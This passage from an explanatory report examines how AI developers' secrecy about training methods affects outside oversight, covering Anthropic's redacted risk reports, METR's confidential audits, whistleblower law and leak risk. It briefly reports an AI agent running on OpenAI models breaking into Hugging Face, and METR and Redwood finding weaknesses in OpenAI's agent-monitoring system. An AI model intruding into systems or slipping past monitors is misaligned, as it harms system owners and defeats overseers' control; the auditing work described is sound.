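| How does Anthropic divide compute between safety and new abilities? | None | Nothing, because Anthropic dropped this check midway |

Withholding the information in the fourth row makes it harder to decide how well companies should protect their methods. Outsiders' estimates of algorithmic progress vary enormously. METR saw a leading developer's own estimates, and publishing them could have narrowed the range considerably.

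Readers also have to trust METR's independence. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It deserves credit for disclosing both, but readers cannot correct for either.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of carrying out its policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster, Brinsa reports. This is plausible because OpenAI's graphs for o1 probably encouraged competitors, and a breakdown of which kinds of training were improving fastest would guide them better. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's revenue, and outsiders cannot tell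 whether a given redaction mainly prevents a dangerous race or mainly prevents competition.

METR's access revealed one discrepancy. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. The fuller version that METR read was less certain, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

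Cotra read the November assessment as showing that Anthropic had passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. Readers could not have settled the matter from the published test scores, because the range of 1.1 to 2.9 extends from well below two to above it.

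### What secrecy does to oversight

Secrecy about methods can delay their spread, but it also keeps information from people who could make AI safer. Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written before the assessment came out, that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can form their own views. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can easily tell whether it did a good job or went easy on the company.

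Cotra also thinks secrecy prevents developers from learning from one another. Exchanging confidential details is legally and socially difficult, so developers rely mainly on what their competitors publish. Cotra often talks to researchers who read rivals' safety reports for help with practical problems such as monitoring but usually find too little detail to copy the work. Shared safety standards will be hard to write while companies don't know what the others do or how well it works.

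Companies could publish much of this detail, such as how they monitor AI agents, without revealing how they train their models. But some safety research also improves products. People who wanted models to do what users intended helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which also made chatbots commercially useful. A company that discovers something similar today can't share the safety benefit without also helping competitors improve their products.

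Employees could warn the public about dangers that auditors miss, but they risk being sued or dismissed. SB 53 protects staff who report a serious danger to public safety, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of major safety incidents, so it may not cover an engineer who trains models. It also protects only reports made to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Federal law allows anyone to disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but a reckless pace of research may not break any law.

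Anthropic has an internal channel for reporting breaches of its policy, and in early 2026 it added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. This helps only people who know enough to ask. At RAND's level 5, Dr Chen doesn't know who works in the compartment next to hers, so she is unlikely to notice a dangerous flaw in that compartment's training method.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's departure from OpenAI involved disputes over both security and secrecy. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had written a memo warning that the company's security was far too weak to keep foreign spies from its weights and key methods. After a security incident, he sent the memo to some board members, which angered the company's leaders. OpenAI later dismissed him for leaking. By his account, the leak was a document about future safety measures that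 he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he considered sensitive. OpenAI denied that his security warnings had led to his dismissal. Without seeing the document, outsiders can't judge whether he gave away anything important.

Secrecy also means that the people who best understand how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating are mostly its own employees, many of whom own shares in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions because without them there would be no report at all, but thinks Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the full version and read it. That would let elected officials weigh the evidence, but they and their staff would also have to keep the company's secrets.

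### Auditors with confidential access

Most developers that want outside scrutiny without publishing their methods have turned to auditors, who read the confidential evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". In October 2026 the company therefore began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, says that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It and other companies have signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to use independent auditors or evaluators.

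This approach developed over about a year. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. The next large review (METR, 2026) was more critical. It found in May 2026 that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own tests of the model. The February report depended heavily on non-public evidence, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not examine whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

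Auditors have also worked with several companies at once. backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* describes a study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought. Each company received a private report and decided which of its non-public evidence METR could publish, but none could edit the findings. At OpenAI, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's AI agents, and found some. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

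Deeper access seems to come with heavier redaction. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut the review but did neither. Weeks later, it removed most of the best evidence from the assessment for which METR had seen its training data and forecasts. How much can be published also depends on the subject. When METR investigated how an agent running on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, it could publish enough that, in Cotra's opinion, a careful reader could interpret the incident about as well as she could. It is hard to explain why research is accelerating without revealing training methods, which an account of an agent's actions can leave out.

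Secrets can also leak from auditors. In March 2026, attackers stole a digital key from METR and used it to run up a large bill on public models. In May, someone probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

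An audit adds less risk when more people already know the secret. Using Nevo's figure of 98% trust in each person, six auditors would raise the chance of a leak from 33% to 41% for a secret that 20 people know, but would make almost no difference for one that 200 people know. Giving auditors access therefore adds the most risk for the few methods that a company has kept to a small group. For those, auditors could work on the company's own computers and take no copies.

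Even a well-informed auditor may have no power. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Britain's AISI could not properly test the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 safeguards, and that companies don't have to act on what evaluators find. SB 53 doesn't require outside audits, but the EU Code asks signatories to use independent evaluators, with exceptions.

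Nobody outside the company currently decides whether a redaction is justified. SB 53 comes closest to providing a check, but only for the documents it requires developers to publish. Developers may remove trade secrets from these documents, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The same rule could apply to auditors' reports. Anthropic could also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust decide. The Trust elects some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. Since April 2026 it has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the choice of reviewer, but Anthropic did not announce any power over redactions at the time.

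Because methods go out of date, companies could also publish most of the redacted evidence after a year or two, when competitors would gain little from it. Other scientists could then check whether METR judged the evidence well, but they would still have to trust METR's assessment of how fast research is accelerating now.
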